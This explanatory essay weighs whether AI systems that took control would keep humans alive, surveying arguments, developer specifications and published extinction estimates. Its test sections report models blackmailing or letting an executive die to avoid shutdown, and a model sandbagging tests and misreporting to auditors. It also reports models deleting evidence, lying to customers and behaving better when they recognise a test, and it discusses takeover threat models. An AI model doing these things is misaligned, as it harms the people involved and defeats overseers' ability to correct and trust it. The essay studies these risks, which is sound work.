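A developer who cares about human survival may also decide that stopping alone would achieve nothing, because a competitor would take over the work. If 20 companies each add equally to a 10% risk, one that withdraws lowers the risk by half a percentage point at most, and by nothing if the others take over its work. The risk could therefore remain even if everyone involved cared about humanity. A smaller group of decision-makers would find it easier to agree to stop, as Davidson argues, but also to agree on a plan that protected only themselves.

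## Whether powerful AI systems would care if people live

If AI systems replaced these decision-makers, humanity's survival could depend on whether the systems themselves cared about people at all. An AI could spare people while giving up almost nothing, so slight concern might be enough, provided it was for the right thing and lasted. Here, an AI cares whether people live if it would give up something else it values to keep them alive, whether or not it has feelings.

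### Where care could come from

AI companies train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, most of which treats killing people as wrong. They then train the models further to be helpful and to refuse to do harm. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* cites OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, as evidence that this moral training generalises well. Barnett thinks it more plausible that the training worked, as we would normally assume of a person, than that GPT-4 predicted what a moral person would say without caring about morality. He also expects people to be able to correct AI slightly smarter than themselves, because judging an action is usually easier than devising one. He accepts that the evidence from GPT-4 doesn't settle what will happen with AI smarter than people.

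Christiano argues that an AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that created it and has dealt with it throughout its existence, even if its training doesn't go well. He thinks that minds form preferences in a messy way and that few end up with simple, consistent ones. He admits that the AI could also end up with a slight wish for people to be gone.

An AI that doesn't care about people might still keep them alive in exchange for something from aliens or other distant beings who want humans to survive. A commenter on Greenblatt's post doubts that many such beings exist, because they would have to be sad that humans in particular were gone, even if a trillion happy creatures lived somewhere else.

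The same commenter gives about a 1% chance that care acquired in training would save people after a takeover. Many things would have to go right for an AI to care about people for their own sake, and an AI that turned out that well would probably not have taken over. Suppose, for illustration, that 900 of 1,000 powerful AI systems care about people, and that 1% of these take over, compared with 20% of the other 100. Nine of the 29 takeovers, or 31%, would then be by systems that care about people.

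This is a good objection to relying on strong care, since strong care would prevent most takeovers. It is much weaker against relying on slight care, because an AI that would give up a millionth of its resources for people might seize power almost as readily as one that would give up nothing. If both kinds were equally likely to seize power, 90% of takeovers would be by AI that cared slightly.

### Care in a distorted form

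Yudkowsky and Soares reply that slight care probably wouldn't do people much good. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online supplement to their book, they argue that acting nicely 95% of the time doesn't make an AI 95% nice, and that such an AI won't necessarily give people a proportionate share of the future. They doubt that an AI would pick up a preference for "free people getting what they want" just because the idea occurs in its training data. Even if it did, its other preferences would affect how it acted on that preference, much as people who want to preserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children.

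The preference is also vague. Yudkowsky and Soares list ways of satisfying it that most people would not have in mind, including these:

| What the AI does | Do people live? | Are they free? |
|---|---|---|
| Grants every wish, until somebody wishes for humanity to be destroyed | No | Briefly |
| Counts nearly all animals as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous | Perhaps not | Probably not |
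| Copies everyone's brain into a simulation, where the first to master it become permanent dictators | Only if uploaded minds count | Only the dictators |
| Governs people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years | Yes | Not entirely |
| Lets people change, but steers them towards its own strange tastes | Yes, at least at first | No |

Yudkowsky and Soares offer these futures as illustrations, not predictions, and the answers in the last two columns are debatable. But people stay alive in some of the futures, so the argument is much stronger as a case that slight care wouldn't give people a good life than as a case that they would die out.

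How an AI cares about people bears most directly on extinction if the AI replaces them with something it likes better. Greenblatt's commenter expects that an AI with some leftover concern for humans would nearly always end up with crude simulated people who praise its work around the clock. *Niceness is unnatural* gives a general reason to expect such results. Human kindness has many specific details because it evolved as one of many things that happened to help our ancestors reproduce, and a very different mind would probably fill in those details differently.

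Whether an AI would replace people depends on what it cares about. An AI that only wanted something human-like to exist might prefer substitutes to living people, much as someone who likes woodland may cut down a dull wood and plant a prettier one. It would have no use for substitutes if it cared about particular living people, just as hardly anyone would take their friends apart to build more amusing ones.

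Yudkowsky and Soares think developers would not have to list every human value if they could make an AI want to do what people mean, or what people would want if they were wiser. They think humanity could manage this in principle, but not with current training methods and not while racing to build AI.

### Impatience and neglect

An AI that cared slightly about people might still let its industrial expansion kill them. Greenblatt thinks this could happen if the AI was impatient, was racing other AI systems, or never got round to acting on such a small priority.

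The amount of impatience required turns out to be tiny. If an AI discounts the future at a rate *ρ* per year, putting all its plans back by *d* years costs it a share of their value equal to

1 − *e*<sup>−*ρd*</sup> ≈ *ρd*.

Greenblatt thinks an AI that cares slightly about people might not spare them if a month's delay meant losing much more than a millionth of what it values. The loss would be that large at any discount rate well above 0.0012% a year. At 3%, an ordinary rate for a human investor, a month's delay would lose the AI 0.25% of what it values. An AI with that discount rate would spare people only if it cared about them 2,500 times as much as an AI willing to give up just a millionth.

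An AI may well be more patient than a human investor, since it doesn't grow old. An impatient AI also has less reason to seize power, so the systems most likely to take over may be the ones for which a month's delay matters least.

Neglect is harder to assess. Greenblatt thinks an AI running a very large industrial expansion might be better than human organisations at small tasks such as looking after people, and he considers this kind of failure plausible but unlikely. An AI capable of rebuilding the solar system could presumably assign a few copies of itself to the task, but it would have to do so before its factories made the Earth uninhabitable.

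### Competition between AI systems

An AI system in a race with another can lose a lot by sparing people. Suppose that two AI systems have equal numbers of factories and that each can double its own every month. One of them pauses for a month to move people into shelters. When it resumes, its rival has twice as many factories, and its own share of the total has fallen from a half to a third. If both had paused, each would still have half, and the delay would have made almost no difference to them in the long run. Two AI systems that both cared slightly about people could therefore kill everyone because each would fall behind if it were the only one to wait.

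Two AI systems competing to expand would both gain from an agreement to pause, and each could easily see whether the other was still building factories. That makes an agreement more likely than in many human arms races, but it has to include every AI system with the means to expand. Greenblatt points out that if even some of them want to expand fast, they will, unless the others reach a deal with them or fight them. Soares doesn't expect long struggles over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. There would then be no race, and people's survival would depend entirely on that AI's goals.

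Competition could also change the goals of AI systems. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that even nonliving things without genes can evolve. Evolution needs only three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Web browsers evolved this way as companies copied what users liked about Chrome and Microsoft eventually retired Internet Explorer. Companies likewise adapt AI systems to different jobs, base new versions on old ones, and copy the most successful.

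Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish AI, meaning AI that behaves in ways that help it spread but leave people worse off, whatever its motives. One company might tell its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI can do everything the first can, and sometimes more, so it will tend to earn more money and other companies will copy it. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), an AI also behaves selfishly in this sense if it helps people build a more intelligent successor that they understand less well, because people then have less control.

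Hendrycks bases the general argument on the Price equation, which describes how the average level of any trait changes from one generation to the next. Let *z* be how much a particular AI cares about people and *w* the number of successors it has, and let *Z* and *W* be the averages of these. Then

*W* Δ*Z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*).

The first term on the right is negative if AI systems that care about people tend to have fewer successors. The second term is positive if new versions care more than the versions they replace.

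Hendrycks's argument mainly concerns the first term, but developers and their customers now strongly influence both. This makes AI development more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild, and dog breeders have produced animals that are unusually fond of people. But customers can select only for what they notice, and Hendrycks observes that an AI that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful. He also expects companies to stop checking AI decisions after months or years without a mistake, and to let AI systems develop the next generation. Once that happens, the comparison with breeding would no longer hold.

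Even without breeders, selection removes expensive care much faster than cheap care. Suppose that 99% of AI systems care about people and that caring reduces the number of successors by a fraction *s* in each generation. After *n* generations the ratio of caring to uncaring systems is

99 × (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *s* is 1%, fewer than 0.5% of systems still care after 1,000 generations. If *s* is a billionth, more than 97% still care after a billion generations. A billion generations is a very long time even for AI, though Hendrycks thinks that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime.

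Competition affects whether an AI's slight care for people would last. An AI with no close rivals would give up almost nothing by caring slightly, so natural selection would hardly affect the care. In a race, the same care could leave an AI with half the factories it would otherwise have had, and selection would quickly remove the care.

Hendrycks thinks that unprecedented global coordination could stop the process by preventing the competition. He also suggests building better motives into AI, limiting what it can do, and setting up institutions that reward cooperation. AI systems that cared about people could help, since they would have a reason to check that their successors cared too. A rich society of AI systems would probably have the resources for such checks, but any one system might skip them if it was about to fall behind.

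### What developers tell their models

For now, companies try to make their models care about people by writing down how the models should behave and training them accordingly. Anthropic's document for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution*, dates from January 2026. Amanda Askell is its main author, and Carlsmith, whose case for AI takeover was described earlier, wrote significant parts of it. In it, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will care about the people it works with and about humanity as a whole. The document generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, but it includes a few rules that Claude must never break. One of these forbids Claude to "kill or disempower" humanity, according to Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI 'constitution'* (2026).

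Anthropic also tells Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI, and for now puts this above acting ethically in general. Anthropic's reason is that training is unreliable, so a version of Claude could have harmful values without anyone, including Claude, realising. Claude may still refuse to help with something it considers wrong, but it should not try to stop the appropriate people from halting or retraining it. The constitution applies to the general-purpose models that Anthropic sells to the public, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

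OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The October 2025 version begins with "red-line principles", one of which is that nobody should ever use OpenAI's models to facilitate extremely serious harms, such as crimes against humanity. OpenAI released a new version on 29 October 2026, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how the document was reorganised around five values, including minimising harm and being faithful to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged. Under a new section, models should support people's attempts to oversee, correct or shut them down, and should report signs that an AI is misaligned.

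The update also removed a section that told models to love humanity. OpenAI classed this as deleting guidance on style. Mowshowitz thinks it was a mistake, because loving humanity is not a matter of style. But the change fits OpenAI's general approach. *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone. The updated spec also warns that a model that privately decides "what future society should choose" takes that decision away from people.

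The two companies' approaches overlap a great deal, but they would protect people in different ways if people lost their influence over AI. An AI that only carries out human intentions is as safe as the people instructing it. It provides little protection if nobody can instruct it, or if the only people who can do so want everyone else dead. An AI that values human life for its own sake might still protect people in those cases, but it might also resist correction if its values were slightly wrong. Anthropic puts oversight first to avoid that danger.

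A rule against killing is also narrower than concern for human survival, because an AI could obey the rule and still do nothing while another company's machines polluted the air. A list of forbidden acts can't fully replace Bales's safeguard, which is people who want humanity to continue and act on that desire.

Neither document shows what the models value. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec. Both companies wrote these documents for present systems, not for ones able to run the world. But Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for today's models is likely to influence much more powerful ones. If so, dropping a line about loving humanity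 now could affect those later systems.

### How models behave when lives are at stake

*Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, is the best-known test of whether models would let someone die. Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, an executive who planned to replace the model became trapped in a server room with too little oxygen to survive. The model could cancel an automatic alert that would have called the emergency services. Most of the models did so at least some of the time when they also had a goal that conflicted with the executive's plans. In a milder scenario, the model found out that the executive about to shut it down was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did in 80%.

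Lynch and colleagues deliberately left the models few other options, and they knew of no case of a model behaving this way in real use. All these models are now obsolete, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current models behave. But the results show that a model could be trained extensively to be helpful and harmless and still put its task ahead of a person's life.

In other 2025 tests, carried out before GPT-5's release, the safety organisation Apollo Research found that the model sometimes gave auditors false measurements, broke promises not to use forbidden tools, and deliberately did badly on tests so that nobody would remove its abilities. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 deceived people less often than an earlier OpenAI model, and that telling it to pursue a single goal above everything else significantly affected how much it did so.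 This weakens the hope that care for people will hold up under pressure, because owners competing with one another have strong reasons to give such orders.

Tests in early 2026 found similar conduct when no lives were at stake. *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6* describes a hacking exercise in which GPT-5.3-Codex set off an alarm, found a password left in the system's records, and used it to delete the evidence. In a simulation of a vending-machine business, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a $3.50 refund, then debated whether to pay it because "every dollar counts". It also lied and fixed prices, and earned more than any previous model. As in the 2025 scenarios, each model had a target, and something that should have limited how it pursued that target failed to do so.

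Whether AI systems would keep caring about people may also depend on whether they try to influence their own training. A model might reason about how its actions during training would shape later models. An AI that cared about people might use such reasoning to preserve that care through later training. But an AI with bad goals could preserve them in the same way, and its developers would find it harder to correct.

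### What tests can show about AI with power

A model may pass a test for reasons that would not apply if it were in charge. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe an AI that researchers rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the AI learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Training a model to protect people could go wrong in the same way. As long as people reward the model for protecting them, it behaves the same whether it has learned to protect people or to please its supervisors. Its behaviour differs only once the supervisors have lost their power, and by then it is too late to find out which one it learned.

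Models also increasingly notice when they are being tested. In the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was being tested. Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. OpenAI describes how a model can correctly recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that the testers want it to follow dangerous instructions. Researchers often could not tell from the model's elaborate reasoning whether it believed it was in a test.

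A model that harms nobody in 1,000 independent test runs could still have a true harm rate of about 0.3%, because a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 runs about 5% of the time. At that rate, an AI that made a million similar decisions would cause harm about 3,000 times. This calculation assumes that the later decisions resemble those in the test, which may not hold for decisions about something like the world's food supply, because no test can give a model real control of it.

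*Niceness is unnatural* also raises the possibility that gaining power would change the AI. Power often corrupts people, and it might corrupt an AI in an unfamiliar way that nobody had thought to guard against. Even an accurate test of a model without power could then be a poor guide to how that model would act once it had power.

Bad results in these tests are more informative than good ones. A model that lets an executive die to avoid being replaced doesn't have reliable concern for human life, unless it recognized the scenario as fictional and was playing a role. But if a model rescues the executive every time, it may care about people or may have learned what its testers want.

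### How people have treated other species

People are the only example so far of a species much more intelligent than the rest, and their treatment of animals supports both sides. The usual warning is the decline of horses, which Soares, in a post discussed earlier, notes was dramatic after the invention of the car. The United States had around 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and only about three million by 1960. Soares adds that the remaining horses exist because some people like having them. The number has since risen to between six and seven million, even though hardly anybody needs a horse for work.

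Cows are still numerous because they are useful. Soares suspects that they will stay numerous only until people can make meat and milk more cheaply without them. A sufficiently advanced AI could likewise replace human workers or trading partners with something better. Being useful would then no longer protect people, just as it stopped protecting workhorses once machines could do their work.

Human affection has saved some wild animals but not others. Przewalski's horse, a wild relative of the domestic horse, disappeared from the wild in the 1960s. Zoos bred it from about a dozen captured ancestors, and herds live in Mongolia again. The baiji, a dolphin found only in China's Yangtze River, was also admired, and Chinese law protected it, but fishing gear meant for other animals kept killing it. A six-week search of the river in 2006 found none. The baiji illustrates the neglect that Greenblatt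 worries about, because people wanted it to survive, but not enough to clear the river of nets and hooks in time.

Most bird and mammal species have fared better than the baiji. Between 1% and 2% of known species in these groups have died out since 1500, although many more are in danger. But people have never been able to use the whole planet, and they need some of the same air, water and soil as other animals. An AI might need none of these, so it could damage the environment far more without harming itself.

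People would also have advantages that no animal has had. They can explain what they want, and an AI trained on their writing would know more about them than people know about dolphins. They are also a single, conspicuous species. Most of the species that people have wiped out were obscure, and protecting them all would have meant keeping track of thousands, while an AI would have to keep track of only one. Unlike animals, however, people might be able to build a rival to the AI.

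## Estimates of how often loss of control would end in extinction

Few people have estimated how likely extinction would be if AI took control. Most published figures are for disaster in general, including disasters that some people would survive. The most detailed exception is Greenblatt's estimate for Redwood Research, which depends heavily on whether AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive.

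### How Greenblatt reaches one in four

Greenblatt considers three ways in which everyone might die after an AI takeover. The largest danger is industrial expansion. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has some motive to spare people, either because it cares or because somebody else would reward it. He then gives a 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough, for example because the AI is impatient or in a race. The chance that people have this protection and it works is

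0.85 × 0.80 = 68%,

which he rounds to 70%. He also sees perhaps a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, which would overcome most of these obstacles, so he lowers the 20% to 15%. The protection then works about 72% of the time and fails 28% of the time. After a small allowance for AI that doesn't want to expand quickly, he puts the chance that industry kills a large fraction of humanity at 25%, and the chance that it kills everyone at 15%. He gives no calculation for the step from 25% to 15%.

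The AI might also want to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing them. Greenblatt thinks this could happen because people feature so heavily in AI training that a system might acquire odd preferences about them. He adds 4% for extinction happening this way. He also gives a 5% chance that the takeover itself kills everyone, provided that industry doesn't.

These figures add up to 24%. Since the 5% applies only to the 85% of cases in which industry spares somebody, the total is nearer 23%, and if the three dangers are independent it is

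1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 22%.

Greenblatt calls it about 25%, which is fair for an estimate this rough. He thinks that around 35% of people would die in the other 75% of cases, so the expected share of people killed is

0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 51%.

The estimate covers only some of the ways people could lose their influence. Greenblatt uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems seize power, which excludes cases where they gain it through deals with people and mostly keep those deals. He also excludes cases where a group of people controls the AI, so his 25% does not cover gradual disempowerment or rule by a few people. He counts extinction only if it happens within 300 years of the takeover. A population of eight billion that shrank by 1% a year would still number almost 400 million after 300 years, so he would not count its eventual extinction.

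### What happens if slight care is unlikely

The commenter who doubted that care acquired in training would save people gave no more than a 10–15% chance that AI would have even a slight motive to spare them. Most of that probability came from possible trade with aliens. Greenblatt puts the same chance at 85%.

The effect on the total depends on a step that Greenblatt doesn't explain. He may be assuming that industry kills everyone only when the AI has no motive to spare people, which he thinks is 15% likely, and that somebody survives when the motive exists but is too weak. Or he may be assuming that about half of all failures of protection end in extinction, whatever their cause. The table applies each assumption separately and leaves the 4% and 5% unchanged.

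| Chance of at least a slight motive | Risk of extinction if industry kills everyone only when AI has no motive | Risk of extinction if about half of all failures kill everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 22% | 22% |
| 50% | 54% | 37% |
| 12.5% (the commenter) | 89% | 53% |

The middle column fits better with Greenblatt's view that an AI with all the power and no motive to keep people alive would let them all die. Someone who accepts that view and the commenter's figure should therefore expect extinction after a takeover. Their disagreement comes almost entirely from one input, which neither has measured.

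Greenblatt doesn't think that how likely extinction is after an AI takeover should change what people do very much. He thinks a takeover would be terrible even if everyone survived, so he would act in much the same way whether the risk was 10% or 90%. Christiano has said something similar about his own priorities. A participant in the discussion under Soares's post objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so the difference between 10% and 90% is enormous to them.

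### Christiano's figures and two forum estimates

In 2023 Christiano published a list of probabilities that kept death and loss of control apart. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, made up of 15% for AI that people build and 7% for later AI that those systems build. He put the chance that most people die within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, with 11 percentage points from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as a more destructive war. So on his figures, most people die in

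0.11 ÷ 0.22 = 50%

of takeovers. In a comment under Soares's post he likewise thought that billions of deaths were closer to 50% likely than 99%.

By "most" Christiano meant more than half, so four billion people could survive a disaster that he would count. His figures therefore suggest that, if there is a takeover, the risk of extinction in the first decade is at most about 50%, but they don't show how much lower it is.

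Christiano's estimates, unlike Greenblatt's, allow a comparison between futures with and without a takeover. If the 9 percentage points from other causes all belong to the 78% of futures without a takeover, most people die in about 12% of those futures. Mass death is then roughly four times as likely with a takeover as without one. This supports Bales's claim that losing influence raises the danger, at least as a description of what Christiano believes, though it concerns mass death and not extinction.

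Christiano's list of estimates was designed to separate these outcomes, but in one place he conflated extinction with most people dying. He put the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future at 46% by adding 22% for takeover, 15% for other mistakes and 9% for "additional extinction", although the 9% was his figure for most people dying. When a reader asked about this, he replied that he had been imprecise and had treated the two as nearly the same.

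Another participant in the same discussion started by setting aside 33% for futures that fit none of the usual categories. In the remaining 67%, the participant gave a 10% chance of catastrophic misuse, and otherwise a 40% chance that AI becomes able to take over before people learn to align it. The chance of takeover is then

0.67 × 0.90 × 0.40 ≈ 24%.

The participant expected many people to live reasonable lives in about half of these takeovers, and so put the chance of everyone dying at 15–20%. That range matches a 12% chance from takeover plus about 7% from misuse. The chance of extinction given a takeover is again around a half, but only if everyone dies in every takeover that doesn't go reasonably well.

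A much gloomier forum estimate gives a 90% chance of disempowerment and a 30% chance of extinction over the next few years, assuming that developers build AGI in that time. The two add up to 120%, so they must overlap by at least 20 percentage points. If every extinction counts as disempowerment, the overlap is 30 points and the conditional risk is

0.30 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 33%.

With the smallest possible overlap, the conditional risk would be 22%. The forecaster expected most of the extinction risk to come from people misusing AI, or from rogue AI systems that would later regret killing everyone or were untypical of AI civilisation as a whole. Some of those deaths might happen before people lost their influence. If misuse by people still in charge accounted for 10 of the 30 percentage points of extinction risk, people would lose their influence while alive in 80% of futures and later die out in 20%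 of all futures, making the conditional risk 25%.

### What surveys of AI researchers combine

The best-known survey figures cannot show how likely extinction would be if humans lost control of AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Randomly assigned groups answered different versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

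| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Share who said at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, with no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The mean was 16.2% for the version with no time limit and 14.4% for the 100-year version. Both are about three times the median because a minority of researchers gave very high answers.

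An answer of 5% could refer almost entirely to extinction or almost entirely to survival without power, so the chance that loss of control would end in extinction could be anywhere from near 0% to near 100%. The same researchers also assigned probabilities, adding up to 100%, to five possible long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean was 9%, but extinction was again only an example of the outcome.

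The wording may also have affected the answers. Failing to control AI is one way AI advances could cause a disaster, so a disaster from loss of control can't be more likely than one from AI advances in general. Yet the median answer was 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI advances in general. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, and the groups differed only slightly, with 51% of the loss-of-control group and 47% of the other saying at least 10%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a slight shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the question's framing.

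Later writers often leave out half of the question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the 14.4% mean as a risk of extinction. It then lists Christiano's 46% alongside other people's estimates of doom, although his figure for most people dying was 20%. It warns that people define "doom" differently, but readers would have to check each original statement to find out which definition it uses.

These results are also three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since then. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. Even an up-to-date survey's results would depend heavily on who was asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard answered an adapted version of the question before an event about AI risk. Their mean answer was 50.5%, three times the researchers'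 mean. They had chosen to attend the event, and their question added the condition that AI development continued "unimpeded".

### Forecasting panels

Forecasting panels usually define their outcomes more carefully, but they have focused on deaths. In the 2022 tournament described earlier, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%, as Grace and colleagues report. The organisers counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained, so some of these outcomes would include survivors. The same groups gave 2.13% and 12% for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Dividing each group's extinction median by its median for mass death suggests that roughly a fifth to a quarter of such disasters would end in extinction. This ratio estimates the risk of extinction after mass death rather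 than after loss of control, and a takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity.

The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned participants put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The organisers defined existential catastrophe as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A commenter pointed out that this definition excludes a takeover that kills billions of people but leaves many others alive and powerless. The organisers agreed that they needed a better definition of AI takeover for future studies.

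They also asked participants when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future. This is close to Bales's idea of disenfranchisement, but a date for one event and a probability for another are not enough to calculate a conditional risk. The question was also ambiguous, since displacement might include cases where people follow the advice of AI systems that faithfully represent them.

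The published results from the Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel do not include an estimate of how often loss of control would end in extinction. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters answered questions in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. The closest published question about power was whether two of the eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040. The median expert gave this a roughly 25% chance if AI progress is rapid. People in those countries would lose influence to other people, so this outcome is closer to partial disenfranchisement than to AI takeover.

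A useful panel would ask each person to estimate three probabilities over the same period: the chance that people lose their influence over AI while still alive, the chance of extinction if they do, and the chance of extinction if they don't.

### Recent warnings about takeover

Christiano's warnings in 2026 attracted more attention than any of these panels, but they are mainly about loss of control. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* that September, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and said that most people "could die" if it happened. Semafor reported this statement under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). The article also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, who did speak of extinction and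 called 10% "a not unreasonable estimate".

In November lectures published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano called the risk of an AI takeover within three years high. By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world as people do now, and that a president could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon afterwards. But he also described what would be lost "even if we don't die", so he does not equate takeover with extinction.

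He told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. This doesn't imply extinction either. The most likely cause of death can still have a probability below 50%, and everyone in the audience could die in a disaster that billions of other people survive.

*Член на борда на OpenAI* ("A member of OpenAI's board"), from the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, reports that Christiano also gave a chance of perhaps 20% that misaligned AI would prevent people from living normally in the next year, whether by killing them, enslaving them or causing collateral damage. Much of this would fall short of an irreversible loss of control. He may have become more pessimistic in the two months since his 4% estimate in September, but comparing the two figures doesn't show by how much.

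Other researchers have given figures for extinction itself. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several, which the table lists alongside Christiano's.

| Who | Outcome | Period and conditions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | Three years | 15% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | If developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can | About 50% |
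| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Extinction | No period given | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

Hubinger's 10% and Christiano's 15% cover different periods, and Hubinger may think a takeover much more likely than Christiano does, so dividing the first figure by the second doesn't show that two-thirds of takeovers would end in extinction. Someone who agrees with Christiano about the 15% could still put the risk of extinction over those three years at 1% or at 14%.

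People who worry about gradual disempowerment often deliberately combine the two outcomes. David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects that people "could be completely disempowered and go extinct" and thinks this may be more likely than not (Krueger 2026). His co-author David Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that he put the chance of doom by 2100 at 70–80%. He defined doom as the destruction of almost everything he values, and said that people might not be literally dead but might exist as poor digital copies that nobody ever ran.

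Duvenaud's answer also depends on what he would count as a good future. If he valued a world of thriving, competitive beings that had replaced humanity, his figure would be only 5–10%, about a tenth of his actual estimate, even though he would expect the same events. People might die out in many of the futures he would no longer count as doom. A person's probability of doom can therefore be much lower or much higher than their probability of extinction.

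### Why agreement would be weak evidence

The estimates that separate loss of control from extinction fall into a fairly narrow range. Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at 25%, the more pessimistic forum estimate implies 22–33%, and Christiano's figures allow anything up to about 50%. This range may not justify concluding that the answer is probably around a third.

None of these numbers come from observed takeovers, because there haven't been any. Christiano said in Toronto that there is no quantitative model to consult and no set of similar past events from which to take a rate. He described his 2023 figures as having half a significant figure, and said that he might answer 33% one day and 66% the next. Greenblatt's arithmetic makes his reasoning easier to check, but every input is a guess, and multiplying the inputs doesn't make them more accurate.

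The forecasters are not independent of one another either. They write on the same forums, read each other's arguments and often rely on the same idea, that sparing people would take very little of an AI's resources. Greenblatt's notes link to the earlier discussions. The participant who arrived at 24% for takeover noticed that this was close to Christiano's 22% and thought the most likely explanation was that such numbers contain little information.

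Statistics offers a way to see how much shared errors matter. If *n* estimates are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as reliable as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates. With four forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.6. A hundred forecasters with the same correlation would be worth barely two.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. The models learned from much of the same writing, including discussions of the AI Impacts survey, so their agreement on a figure near 10% may mostly reflect what people had already written. Human forecasters have more varied experience, but none of them has lived under AI systems that no longer depend on people.
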